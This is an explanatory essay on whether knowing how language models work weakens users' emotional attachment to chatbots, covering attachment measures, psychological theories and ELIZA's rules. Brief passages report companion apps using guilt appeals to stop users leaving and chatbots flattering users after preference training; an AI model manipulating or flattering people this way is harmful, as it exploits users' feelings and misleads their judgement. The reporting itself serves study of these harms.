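# Does understanding how language models work reduce emotional attachment to them?

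## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Large language models are the programs that generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. Some users grow fond of these chatbots. They confide in one every day, call it a friend or a partner, and grieve when an update changes how it behaves. Chatbot researchers commonly use "attachment" loosely to mean an emotional bond in which a user seeks closeness or comfort from a chatbot and feels distress at losing it.

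Many people assume that users grow attached to language models because they misunderstand them, and that a user who knew how the program produces sentences would not grow attached to it or overtrust it, meaning rely on its answers more than their accuracy warrants. Some safety advice relies on the same idea. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, want designers and policymakers to prioritize transparency and digital literacy, along with ethical guidelines. But Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, write that users who know they are talking to a computational system may still respond to it as though it had a human-like mind.

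If the assumption is true, lessons, labels and plain explanations can protect users cheaply, without taking products away from anyone. If it is false, users need other protections, such as limits on what a companion app may do when they try to leave. Teaching could then even do some harm by persuading those taught that they are safe.

Many people use AI for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. In the UK, about one person in three has used generative AI for companionship or support, and one in 25 has done so daily, according to figures from the government's AI Security Institute cited in *Machine Love?* (Cheung, 2026). Not all of them were looking for a companion. *We interviewed AI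 girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) profiles a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 to work out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude declared their love for each other.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Suppose a user types that she has had an awful day. The function might give a high probability to "I'm" as the start of the reply and then, once "I'm" has been added, to "sorry". Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Many current models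 first generate a long passage of working in the same way, which the user may never see.

The numbers come from training. Developers start with random values and run the function on an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers. They repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the function gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Novels, letters and advice columns often show people consoling one another, so a function that predicts such text well can also generate consolation.

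At this stage the function will continue any text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. To make it a helpful assistant, developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings. People or other models compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Raters tend to favour agreeable replies, and the newsletter writer valethrum, in *We Build Around It*, traces chatbots' tendency to flatter to this step. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that one update had made ChatGPT too flattering. A company can also write a character description, with a name and a manner of speaking, which the software places before every conversation.

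Language models produce text that sounds like a person wrote it. Karami and colleagues coded 2,000 logged ChatGPT replies and the replies to 100 of their own prompts, and found 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, which they attribute to training data or deliberate design. Such behaviour appears even in disclaimers, and one of their examples of self-reference begins "As an AI language model, I can understand that".

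In the usual design, talking to a model does not change its trained numbers. The software gives the model the whole conversation so far with each new message. When a chatbot brings up a user's dog after a month, the product has saved a note or an old transcript and added it to the input. A companion's personality therefore depends on the trained numbers, the character description and the stored notes, and the company can change any of these overnight.

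None of this settles whether a model understands anything or has experiences. Freire and colleagues treat that as a separate question, to take up one capacity at a time, and they do not hold that every psychological description of an AI system is mistaken. Two people can share the same technical understanding and still disagree about whether the model has experiences. People who make the common assumption tend to overlook this and suppose that the explanation leads everyone to the same conclusion.

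### Three kinds of knowledge

"Knowing what a chatbot is" can mean several things, and a person may have one kind of knowledge without the others. The most basic is identity knowledge, which is knowing that the conversation partner is a machine. Some children lack it. In *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, Kitson (2026) reports that parents told researchers in interviews about children who firmly believe somebody lives in the device they talk to.

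Most adults have identity knowledge, but they can still be seriously confused. *Their AI Children Never Had to Go to School*, a post on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, describes two women at an AI conference who told a vendor that their "AI children" were doing very well at school. The school was a chatbot conversation in which the women set homework in English, mathematics and biology. They took offence when the vendor pointed out that the model would already know much of the material. A single anecdote on a personal site is weak evidence, but it illustrates the combination. The women knew they were dealing with AI but lacked mechanism knowledge, the knowledge of how the machine produces its text. With it, they would have understood that homework does not educate a model as it educates a child. They also seem not to have noticed that companion apps themselves encourage users to speak of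 teaching an AI and helping it grow.

Noticing that would have been an example of influence knowledge, which is knowing how a system's design affects its user's feelings and judgement. De Freitas describes an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One guilt appeal was "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics lengthened use in a sample of the general population. A teenager who has read about the audit might recognise the guilt appeal at once without knowing what a token is. She would normally also know that her companion is a machine, though she could still fail to realise that a stranger messaging her online is a bot.

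A person can also have mechanism knowledge without the other kinds. An engineer who trains language models might spend a week flirting on a dating site with a bot she believes is a person. She can explain token probabilities, but she has no identity knowledge of this partner, and she may never have thought about how its operator keeps her writing. The gap between knowledge of mechanism and knowledge of influence is more important here because it can exist without deception. For example, a course on how language models work can cover every step from random numbers to finished reply without mentioning guilt appeals.

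### Four outcomes

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Surveys usually measure one part of it, mind attribution, by asking people what mental capacities a system has. Freire and colleagues note that researchers often sort the answers along two dimensions, agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure). A user may attribute agency to a chatbot but not experience. The related ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot, is the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's text.

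The second outcome is a felt bond, which involves closeness and comfort rather than belief. The third is behaviour, including how much time people spend, what they disclose and how they react to a loss. Behaviour does not always match what people report. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites an earlier study of students that found companionship-style behaviour in the conversation logs of 92.9% of them, while only 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. The fourth outcome is reliance on answers, where the danger is trusting them too much.

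Researchers do not always measure these separately. The survey study *Loneliness to consumption intention* uses a single "bond" construct that combines anthropomorphism, emotional responsiveness and parasocial intimacy. If a lesson led users to rate a chatbot as less human-like, a measure of this kind could show a weaker bond even if they felt just as close to it. Separate questionnaires avoid this problem. A study described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* used one for the strength of the emotional bond, another for anthropomorphism, with items such as "I think AI is alive", and a third for failed attempts to cut back. Measures can also confuse bond with reliance. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes a warning that some scales of "AI dependence" may confuse emotional with functional dependence,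 so that a programmer who depends on a chatbot for help with code could score like a user who depends on it for comfort.

Crossing the kinds of knowledge with the outcomes gives twelve questions, which the common assumption runs together.

| | Mind attribution | Felt bond | Behaviour | Reliance on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity:** it is a machine | Do users who know this still credit it with feelings? | Do they feel less close to it? | Do they disclose less or stop sooner? | Do they check its answers more? |
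| **Mechanism:** how it produces text | Does an explanation lower ratings of its mind? | Does closeness survive the explanation? | Do users who understand it grieve less when it changes? | Do they catch more of its errors? |
| **Influence:** how its design acts on me | Does its warmth look less sincere? | Does the warmth still comfort? | Do users leave despite a guilt appeal? | Do they discount an answer that flatters them? |

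### How researchers measure attachment

Most measures of the bond are questionnaires, and the early ones borrowed from research on human couples. Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University in Japan built the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which kept the two dimensions of adult attachment, according to *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026). These are anxiety, which towards an AI appears as a need for reassurance and a fear of inadequate responses, and avoidance, a discomfort with closeness. Of the 265 people in their main study, nearly three-quarters sought advice from AI and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence, according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* Only the second figure bears much on attachment, since people also seek advice from search engines.

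Later instruments depart further from the human model. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 participants. The scale separately measures emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people), and normative regard (the respect or moral consideration a user gives the AI). A person could score high on normative regard out of philosophical caution, without feeling close to any chatbot.

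Another group of scales comes from media research. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial" in the 1950s for the relationship viewers feel they have with television performers, who do not return it. Researchers in this tradition use questionnaires to ask viewers, for example, whether they miss a favourite newscaster who is away. The idea applies to chatbots insofar as the intimacy is one-sided, but chatbots, unlike newscasters, reply. De Freitas gives this responsiveness as one reason to expect people to form stronger bonds with AI companions than with celebrities.

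### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about whether any of these instruments measures attachment in the strict sense. In the theory that John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed for infants and caregivers, an attached person wants to stay near the attachment figure, feels distress at separation, turns to the figure as a safe haven when upset, and uses the figure as a secure base from which to explore the world. Khan and Blagrove (2026) emphasize the last two in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*. On their reading of Ainsworth, a bond that provides no security is not an attachment, even if it is lasting, specific to one partner and painful to lose.

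By that standard, the published evidence is thin. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of social robots and chatbots for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports their finding that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The records of the review's first literature search did not survive, its set of studies is not exhaustive, and two of the 12 were preprints. Its conclusion also covers only what researchers have demonstrated so far, so better studies might still find attachment.

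De Freitas takes the opposite side and finds all four functions in users of companion apps. For closeness, he points to interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, some of whom kept it open while they worked. For separation distress, he points to Replika users' Reddit posts, which showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health after the app removed erotic roleplay. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. Only a pet ranked higher. For a safe haven, he cites experiments in which a companion temporarily relieved loneliness. He concedes that the case for a secure base is the most tentative.

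Khan and Blagrove would not accept most of this as proof of attachment. They want evidence that people turn to the machine under actual threat or distress, which they define broadly enough to include a tired user alone at three in the morning. Even for a bond that falls short of attachment, they want evidence that the user could have chosen another partner, because hours of use show exposure rather than preference. Guler, Coskun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems* that habit could explain some of the same behaviour.

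De Freitas seems to be right about separation distress, because the comparison with other technologies makes mere disappointment an unlikely explanation. The sceptics are right that most of the tests for security are missing. Neither side denies that users can have strong feelings about a chatbot, so we can ask whether knowledge weakens those feelings without first settling whether they count as attachment. But the dispute does limit what a questionnaire can show. If scores on an attachment scale fell after a lesson on language models, users would be reporting less closeness or less need for reassurance, but we would still need to test whether they turned to the chatbot when upset.

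## Theories of why knowledge would or would not weaken a bond

People commonly assume that attachment to a chatbot comes from a false belief that it understands and cares, and that an accurate explanation of how it works would remove the belief and so weaken the bond. But the explanation might not change the belief, or the belief might have little to do with the bond. Psychologists and philosophers debated both possibilities long before ChatGPT, using pets, desktop computers and novels as examples. Their theories give different reasons why a lesson on language models would or would not weaken the bond.

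### Explanation as a rival to the human analogy

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed three causes to explain when people are likely to anthropomorphize.

Knowledge is one influence on how much people treat a thing as human. People know a great deal about being human and very little about being anything else, so when an unfamiliar thing acts, they start from what they know about humans. They correct that starting point if they have better information about the thing itself. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes this reasoning from the human case as automatic, and notes that features such as eyes or a voice can trigger it.

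Another cause of anthropomorphism is the need to predict and control things. In *Making meaning by seeing human*, Waytz traces this need to effectance motivation, a general desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Attributing intentions to a puzzling thing is one way to make sense of it. For example, an office worker whose printer jams only before deadlines may start to call it spiteful. The remaining cause is the desire for company. Epley and colleagues predict that people who lack social connection to other humans will anthropomorphize more.

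Suppose a man has talked to a companion app every evening for six months and then takes a short course on language models. The course gives him something other than the human case to reason from. It also clears up some puzzles, for example why the app stopped using his sister's name after the company changed how it stores notes. Both effects should lower his ratings of its mind. But the course does nothing about his empty evenings. If loneliness accounts for most of his bond, he should come away with a more accurate picture and much the same attachment. This has an awkward consequence for safety teaching, because lessons should then work least well on lonely users, who have the most reason to seek out a companion. (Strictly, the theory covers anthropomorphism only, and the step from there to attachment is an extension of it.)

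The main difficulty for the theory that knowledge weakens attachment is that an explanation of tokens hardly helps anyone predict what a chatbot will say. A user who understands next-token probabilities still cannot calculate what reply she will get. She can predict it far better by thinking of the chatbot as a cheerful assistant that wants to help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting how something will behave by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, points out that people are especially prone to adopt this stance towards things that use language. So users may keep thinking of chatbots in human terms after learning how they work, because they still need to predict the replies. Experts also talk about machines this way. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, describe AI researchers who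 presented a one-legged hopping robot to a group of computer specialists and told them that it could focus attention and accept punishment, and that it had a personality. Nobody in the room took the robot for a person, but they found it convenient to talk that way.

Capraro suggests that a student who learns that a chatbot produces fluent sentences by predicting the next word may conclude that people do the same. He calls this belief LLMorphism and considers it a bias, since similar output does not show that a similar process produced it. He has no direct evidence yet of how common it is. If a lesson had this effect, it would make people and chatbots seem more alike when it was meant to do the opposite, because it would lower the student's opinion of human conversation but not of the chatbot. Capraro expects the bias to weaken when people attend to differences such as human bodies, needs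 and responsibility for what one says, which a lesson that covers only the mechanism leaves out.

### Social responses without belief

According to the three-factor theory, a person who anthropomorphizes something is drawing a conclusion about it, even if he draws it quickly. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford proposed that people also respond socially to machines without drawing any conclusion. Their theory, "computers are social actors", holds that when a computer gives enough social cues, people automatically follow the rules they use with one another. Nass and Youngme Moon later called such responses "mindless", a term that here refers to attention, not intelligence. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) quotes their description of users committing too early to "overly simplistic scripts drawn in the past".

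The best-known evidence comes from experiments on politeness. People tend to give kinder answers when someone asks about himself than when a third party asks about him. Reeves and Nass use the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds how he was doing. A voter might tell Koch he was doing fine, then give a pollster a lower rating. Reeves and Nass tested whether people show the same politeness when they evaluate a computer.

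The researchers told 22 people that a computer would teach them some facts and that they would then evaluate it. Each person sat alone at a black-and-white machine that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts, and after each one the participant indicated how much they already knew. Participants believed that these answers determined which facts came next, but everyone got the same facts in the same order. The computer then gave them a test, showed which answers were right, and displayed text stating that it had done a great job. Half the participants filled in the evaluation on the computer that had taught them, and the other half used a different computer across the room. Both groups rated how well 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", described the session.

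Those who stayed at the same computer gave it higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if politeness was hiding differences of opinion. Reeves and Nass repeated the experiment with a paper questionnaire in place of the second computer, then with recorded voices in place of text, and found the same pattern both times. The voices did not make people more polite than text had.

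The choice of participants matters most for this question. Reeves and Nass selected people who used computers daily, many of whom wrote programs, because such people were the least likely to think a computer had feelings to hurt. When the researchers later explained their prediction, every participant confidently denied having been polite to a computer and said they never would be. Nobody reported thinking of the programmer either. Those who had used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so consideration for the programmer could not explain why they were franker on the second.

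Reeves and Nass use evolution to explain why people respond socially to media. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so a quick social response was always appropriate, and the brain has not adapted to the change. They say people can override this response by thinking, but doing so takes effort, is hard to sustain, and tends not to happen when someone is tired or busy. They compare it to repeating "it's only a movie" during a frightening film, which helps but makes the plot hard to follow. A companion user who kept token probabilities in mind while the chatbot consoled her might well feel less, but this would also spoil the comfort she opened the app for, so it is hard to see why she would keep doing it.

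On this account, knowing how a system works has little effect on people unless they are thinking about it. The same group's work suggests that this is also true of reliance. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students, all familiar with computers, rank 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. The students then exchanged information with a computer about each item and ranked the items again. The researchers told half of them that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Compared with the others, these students moved their final rankings closer to the computer's and rated its information as better, although it displayed the same information to everyone. Calling the student and the computer the "blue team" had no effect. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer may have had a tactical reason to compromise, without feeling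 any team spirit, but that would not explain why they also rated its information as better.

### Whether familiarity does what knowledge does not

For almost 30 years nobody repeated the politeness experiment exactly. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, did so with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, most in their early twenties. She followed the published scripts closely. In the original study, participants gave the computer an average rating of 5.6 out of 10 when they answered on that same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. In the replication, the average was 5.7 on both. The spread of the answers did not differ either.

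The original result may have been a fluke, since its groups had only about ten people each and the difference between them was suspiciously large. Heyselaar instead favors the explanation that the effect was real in the early 1990s and has since faded. The original participants had extensive experience of e-mail and word processing, but a computer that commented on its own performance was new to them. She therefore suggests that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is emerging. She cites other studies that fit this pattern, including one in which people chatted with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation.

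The replication does not show which of these readings is correct. Heyselaar also mentions a third possibility, that today's students assume all computers share data through the cloud, and so were polite on both machines. Her results are compatible with that, since both of her groups gave ratings about the same as those of the polite group in the original study, and well above those of the frank group. But this is only weak evidence, because ratings by Dutch students in 2022 are not really comparable with ratings by Stanford students three decades earlier. Politeness is also just one of the social responses that Nass and his colleagues studied.

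Even if Heyselaar is right about familiarity, her result is little evidence that teaching people how chatbots work would weaken their attachment. Her students had grown up with computers, but nothing suggests that they understood them better than the programmers in the original experiment did. If the effect faded, exposure is the more likely cause. Attachment to chatbots might likewise decline as people get used to them, with or without lessons. Heyselaar expects chatbots to stop seeming like social actors in the near future.

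There is some evidence against that forecast. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke describes a study in which people read ChatGPT transcripts, knowing that a language model had produced them, and afterwards credited it with more human traits than before. The increase was largest among frequent users, though perhaps they found chatbots human-like from the start. Chatbots are also less repetitive than desktop computers, and companies keep releasing new versions, so their novelty may take a long time to wear off. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study, accepts Heyselaar's finding but still predicts the old effect in chatbots, because they are new and give stronger social cues.

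People treat machines differently from humans in some respects. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had participants hold a text conversation with a computer that replied to everyone from the same script, but told some of them that a person in the next room was typing. Those participants behaved differently from the rest. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites a comparison of customer service conversations in which users' opening messages were 14.5% less polite to language models than to human staff. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the theory that would account for such findings. In the revised version, as technical knowledge spreads and people spend more time with machines, they develop separate habits for dealing with them and apply those habits just as mindlessly. People may also be developing separate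 habits for robots. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday considerateness to robots and found that people did not show them the consideration they show other people.

These results show that people's manners change when they know they are talking to a machine. They are weaker evidence about attachment, since people also drop "please" and "thank you" with close friends.

More basically, the theory does not specify when mindless responses will occur, as Nass and Moon conceded. A review of *The Media Equation* on the computer scientist Paul Dourish's website similarly criticises the book's social rules as so broad that they ignore the context of social behaviour. Lombard and Xu try to repair the theory by sorting cues by strength. They argue that a face, a gaze, a gesture, a human-sounding voice, or a human or animal shape can each produce a social response alone. They class language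 as a weaker cue because it produces one only sometimes, and more reliably when it is warm and informal. If they are right, users should find it easier to avoid responding socially to a chatbot when typing to it than when talking to it aloud.

Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, rank language higher, among the most direct signs of a mind. They cite an experiment in which babies of about a year old watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box later rotated, the babies followed its "gaze", though it had no eyes. This response appears before children can talk, so it is unlikely to depend on any theory of how the box works.

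### Responses that persist against belief

The participants in the politeness experiments did not know that they were being polite, but many chatbot users know exactly what they feel and find it slightly absurd. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a useful model for how the feeling can persist anyway. It consists of two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with the arrowheads reversed. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and is certain that they are equal.

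The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2008 that feelings and impulses can resist belief in a similar way. She attributed this to "alief", a state in which the way things appear triggers an impression, a feeling and an urge to act together. In her best-known example, a visitor steps onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believing that it will hold, yet she trembles and wants to get off. Gendler also cited experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which participants watched sugar go into two clean bottles and stuck a "sodium cyanide" label on one of them themselves. They were then reluctant to drink sugar water made from that bottle.

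A chatbot user could have an alief with roughly the content "someone kind is listening", along with a feeling of warmth and an urge to reply. She could have it while correctly believing that a program is generating the text, so teaching her how the program works would not correct any false belief.

Several writers on chatbots describe tendencies that knowledge may not override. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that humans evolved to detect agents too readily because missing a lion is far more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one. Reinecke also cites a film of moving shapes that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed to participants in the 1940s. All but one participant described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or tried to escape, even though they knew what a triangle was. *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) adapts Coleridge's phrase "willing suspension of disbelief" to argue that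 people accept quickly and doubt slowly with AI, so they have to make a deliberate effort to suspend their belief. The Humanist's *The Illusion of a Good Conversation with AI* compares the experience to biases of judgement that affect experts as well as everyone else.

This theory predicts that what users say on reflection will differ from what they feel in conversation. After a lesson, they would give a chatbot lower ratings on a questionnaire about its mind, but its sympathetic replies would still comfort them. They would check its answers when they had time to think, but in a hurry they might accept an answer because it sounded confident. Gendler held that aliefs change more through habit and rehearsal than through argument, so practice should achieve more than explanation. Reinecke and colleagues propose a lesson that includes some practice. A teacher would explain how language models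 work and then show the class an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet* that discusses a scene Shakespeare never wrote. They present the lesson as an idea to test, and it is aimed at misplaced trust. Catching a chatbot inventing a scene might not make it any less comforting.

The comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines may make these responses look more rigid than they are. Reinecke and colleagues themselves describe an experiment that counts against it. Andersen and colleagues had people search an empty virtual forest for other beings, some in clear air and others in mist. They told some participants that the chance of meeting one was 5% and others that it was 95%. Mist led to more false sightings, but expectations had a larger effect. An optical illusion, by contrast, looks the same whatever the viewer expects. If the impression of an agent depends on expectation, a lesson that changes expectations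 could also change the impression.

How far this applies to chatbots depends on whether using one is like walking in the misty forest. Reinecke and colleagues think it is, because society has not settled what language models are and people fill the gap with their own assumptions. But the walker has to guess whether anything is there at all, while a chatbot user has the kind words in front of her whatever she expects.

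The illusion account also has trouble explaining how long these bonds last. The trembling on the walkway lasts a few minutes, but a bond with a companion app lasts months, during which the user repeatedly decides to open the app, pay for it and tell her friends about it. She has time to reflect on each of these decisions, and her beliefs can influence them. An alief may explain the warmth she feels when she reads a message, but it does not explain these decisions.

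### Make-believe

Readers cry over Anna Karenina without believing that she existed. They also choose to keep reading, sometimes for weeks, so fiction is a better model than illusion for feelings that people cultivate over time. The philosopher Kendall Walton explained such feelings by comparing fiction to children's games. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears will run from a stump, and readers likewise use a novel to play a game in which it is true that Anna suffers. Walton thought that the reader's sorrow differed from ordinary sorrow because it was part of the game, even though it can feel much the same and bring real tears.

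Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter applied this idea to chatbots in a 2026 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, which Neuroscience News summarises in *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. He proposes that users often imagine or pretend that a chatbot has thoughts and experiences, as they do with a character in a film. This fiction is unusual because users help to create it and appear in it as themselves. Roberts thinks the pretence explains why people can be fond of a chatbot yet have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off, and why they do not worry that it gets bored between conversations.

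If Roberts is right, learning how the model works should leave the bond intact, because the user never held the false belief that this knowledge would correct. Film-goers who know how the special effects work still enjoy the film. The knowledge might even help, since someone who understands that a written character description shapes the replies can write a better one and get a companion she likes more. It would weaken the bond only if it spoiled the make-believe.

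Roberts sees the danger in reliance. Readers of a novel do not usually ask a doctor in it for medical advice, but a companion chatbot will answer questions about a user's actual health and today's news in the voice of the same likeable character. The user may then believe its claims because the character is charming. To protect users, a lesson would have to teach them which of the chatbot's statements to treat as part of the story. Understanding tokens would help somewhat, but understanding how the character's charm affects them would probably help more. An essay from Harvard's Department of the History of Science (2026) similarly calls for an "AI-fitness" that covers how to have healthy relationships with chatbots as well as how to write prompts.

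Reeves and Nass rejected make-believe as an explanation of their own results because none of their participants reported pretending. That is weak evidence about companion apps, since nobody would expect people to pretend with a computer that teaches statistics. The grief that Replika users expect to feel at losing their companion is harder to reconcile with the make-believe theory. Readers also mourn when a favourite series ends, so grief alone does not refute Roberts. But some users also think they owe the chatbot moral consideration, so for them switching it off is not like closing a book, and they are either not pretending or have stopped.

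Pretence and belief may also be hard to separate. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Anthropomorphism*, a collection by Airenti, Cruciani and Plebe, includes a study by Rachel Severson and Shailee Woodard, who found that children's role play is associated with anthropomorphism. Pretending could lead to believing, or imaginative children could just do more of both. If long pretence does turn into belief in adults with AI companions, a lesson on how language models work could be useful after all, by reminding them that they began by pretending.

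The make-believe account probably describes only some users well. It fits those who write elaborate characters and talk about them as characters. It fits less well when someone talks to the chatbot every night about her own divorce, because her troubles and the relief she feels are real.

### Desire, and the case for critical literacy

A player can normally stop a game without much regret, so a user who cannot bear to stop talking to a chatbot seems to need something from it. Another account holds that this need maintains the bond. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of four Dutch universities, argues that AI literacy "aims at the wrong target". It opens with Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that his chatbot ELIZA was only a program and still wanted to be alone with it. The post accepts that users need to know that a chatbot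 is a mechanism, but argues that this knowledge does not protect them, because the trouble is often what they want.

The title is a phrase the French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni used to describe disavowal, in which a person admits a fact but goes on as if it made no difference. Disavowal resembles alief, since in both a person's response doesn't match her belief. But an alief persists because of how things appear, while disavowal persists because it satisfies a wish. So if a user became thoroughly bored with a chatbot's style, her alief should fade, but disavowal would last as long as she still had the wish behind it.

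*The dialectic of desire*, another work in the psychoanalytic tradition, goes further and argues that people's relations with chatbots rest partly on a desire not to know. Black and Johanssen (2025) find in one exchange with a chatbot the question of what the other party wants, which they regard as fundamental to human desire. If people do want not to know, clearer explanations will not be enough to weaken the bond, because users could learn how a model works and still not think about it when they talk to a chatbot.

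The post argues against what it considers the strongest version of the literacy position, the "Critical AI Literacies" of the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and colleagues. They reject the technology industry's hype and want students to know enough about computing and human cognition to judge for themselves whether a claim that a machine thinks or understands makes sense. They also want this teaching to be free of the industry's influence. Their programme therefore covers some influence knowledge as well as mechanism knowledge. *Honest Non-Signals* criticizes most AI literacy for concentrating on the technology, on how models work and what training data is, but that criticism largely doesn't apply to critical literacy.

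One reply to the argument from desire is that desires have causes, some of them commercial. People may want an artificial friend partly because a company has advertised one to them. A user who learns that a guilt appeal exists to keep her in the app may be less inclined to stay. Bhat and Long, of Northwestern University, make a compatible argument about design. They distinguish emotional plausibility from emotional truth, and describe how simulated typing, recalled details and an affirming tone create an illusion of care. They call for "literacy-first" design, with features that work against anthropomorphism. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, also attribute part of the ethical problem to the resemblance to human conversation. If the product itself corrects the impression of speaking to a human, users do not have to recall how it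 works when they least want to.

Whether knowledge weakens a bond depends on whether the desire behind it rests on a belief. If a user wants someone to understand her and a lesson convinces her that the chatbot understands nothing, she can no longer believe it gives her what she wants, though she may still wish it could. Another user wants to read something kind before he goes to sleep. The chatbot gives him that, and learning how it works does not change this. The 4TU.Ethics argument is therefore strong for users like him but somewhat overstated for users like her, although even she might finish the lesson still convinced that the chatbot understands her.

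As it stands, the argument from desire can also be made to fit any result, because its defenders can attribute a failed lesson to strong desire and a successful one to weak desire. Researchers could test it by asking users beforehand what they want from a chatbot and predicting from their answers who will respond to teaching. Lonely users would be the obvious group to start with. The three-factor theory makes the same prediction about them, at least for anthropomorphism, without relying on psychoanalysis.

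### Predictions for a lesson on how the machine works

Most of these theorists were not writing about companion chatbots, and none made predictions for all three outcomes below, so several entries extend their reasoning. All the entries concern lessons on how the models work. A single finding would rarely decide between the accounts. If users rated a chatbot's mind lower after a lesson but felt just as close to it, that would count against the common assumption but fit nearly every other account in the table. Researchers could separate those accounts only by knowing whether the users who changed were lonely, new to the chatbot, or treating the relationship as play, and whether the change lasted when they went back to using the app as usual.

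| Account | Mind attribution | Felt bond | Reliance on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-factor theory** | Falls, but less in lonely users | Changes little where loneliness drives it | Falls where trust came from seeing a mind in the system |
| **Computers as social actors** | Stated belief is already low, and automatic responses continue | Changes little after a lesson, but may fade with familiarity | Continues unless the user makes an effort to doubt |
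| **Alief** | Falls when users reflect | Warmth persists, though practice may wear it down | Falls when users have time to check and returns when they hurry |
| **Make-believe** | Is already low and stays low | Stays the same unless the lesson spoils the game | Falls only if users learn which statements to treat as fiction |
| **Desire** | Falls in what users say, with little effect on what they do | Lasts as long as the want behind it | Continues where users want reassurance more than accuracy |

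## Case reports: ELIZA and experts who became attached

Several of these theories predict that a person could understand a chatbot well and still grow fond of it. One way to check is to look for such people. Writers on the subject usually begin with the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA. She wanted to be alone with the program. How strongly her case supports the prediction depends partly on what there was to understand about ELIZA.

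### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA followed a script, a separate file of rules that users could edit or replace. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can say "Tell me about boats" without sounding ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, so the program needed almost no facts about the world.

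Weizenbaum (1966) explains ELIZA's rules with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a small dictionary of keywords. "You" is a keyword with a list of patterns, which Weizenbaum calls decomposition rules. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits this pattern, so the program cuts it into four parts: "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern has a reassembly rule, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, where 3 stands for the third part. The typewriter then prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

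ELIZA does nothing with the word "hate" except copy it into its reply. If a user typed "It seems that you varnish me", the program would produce "What makes you think I varnish you?"

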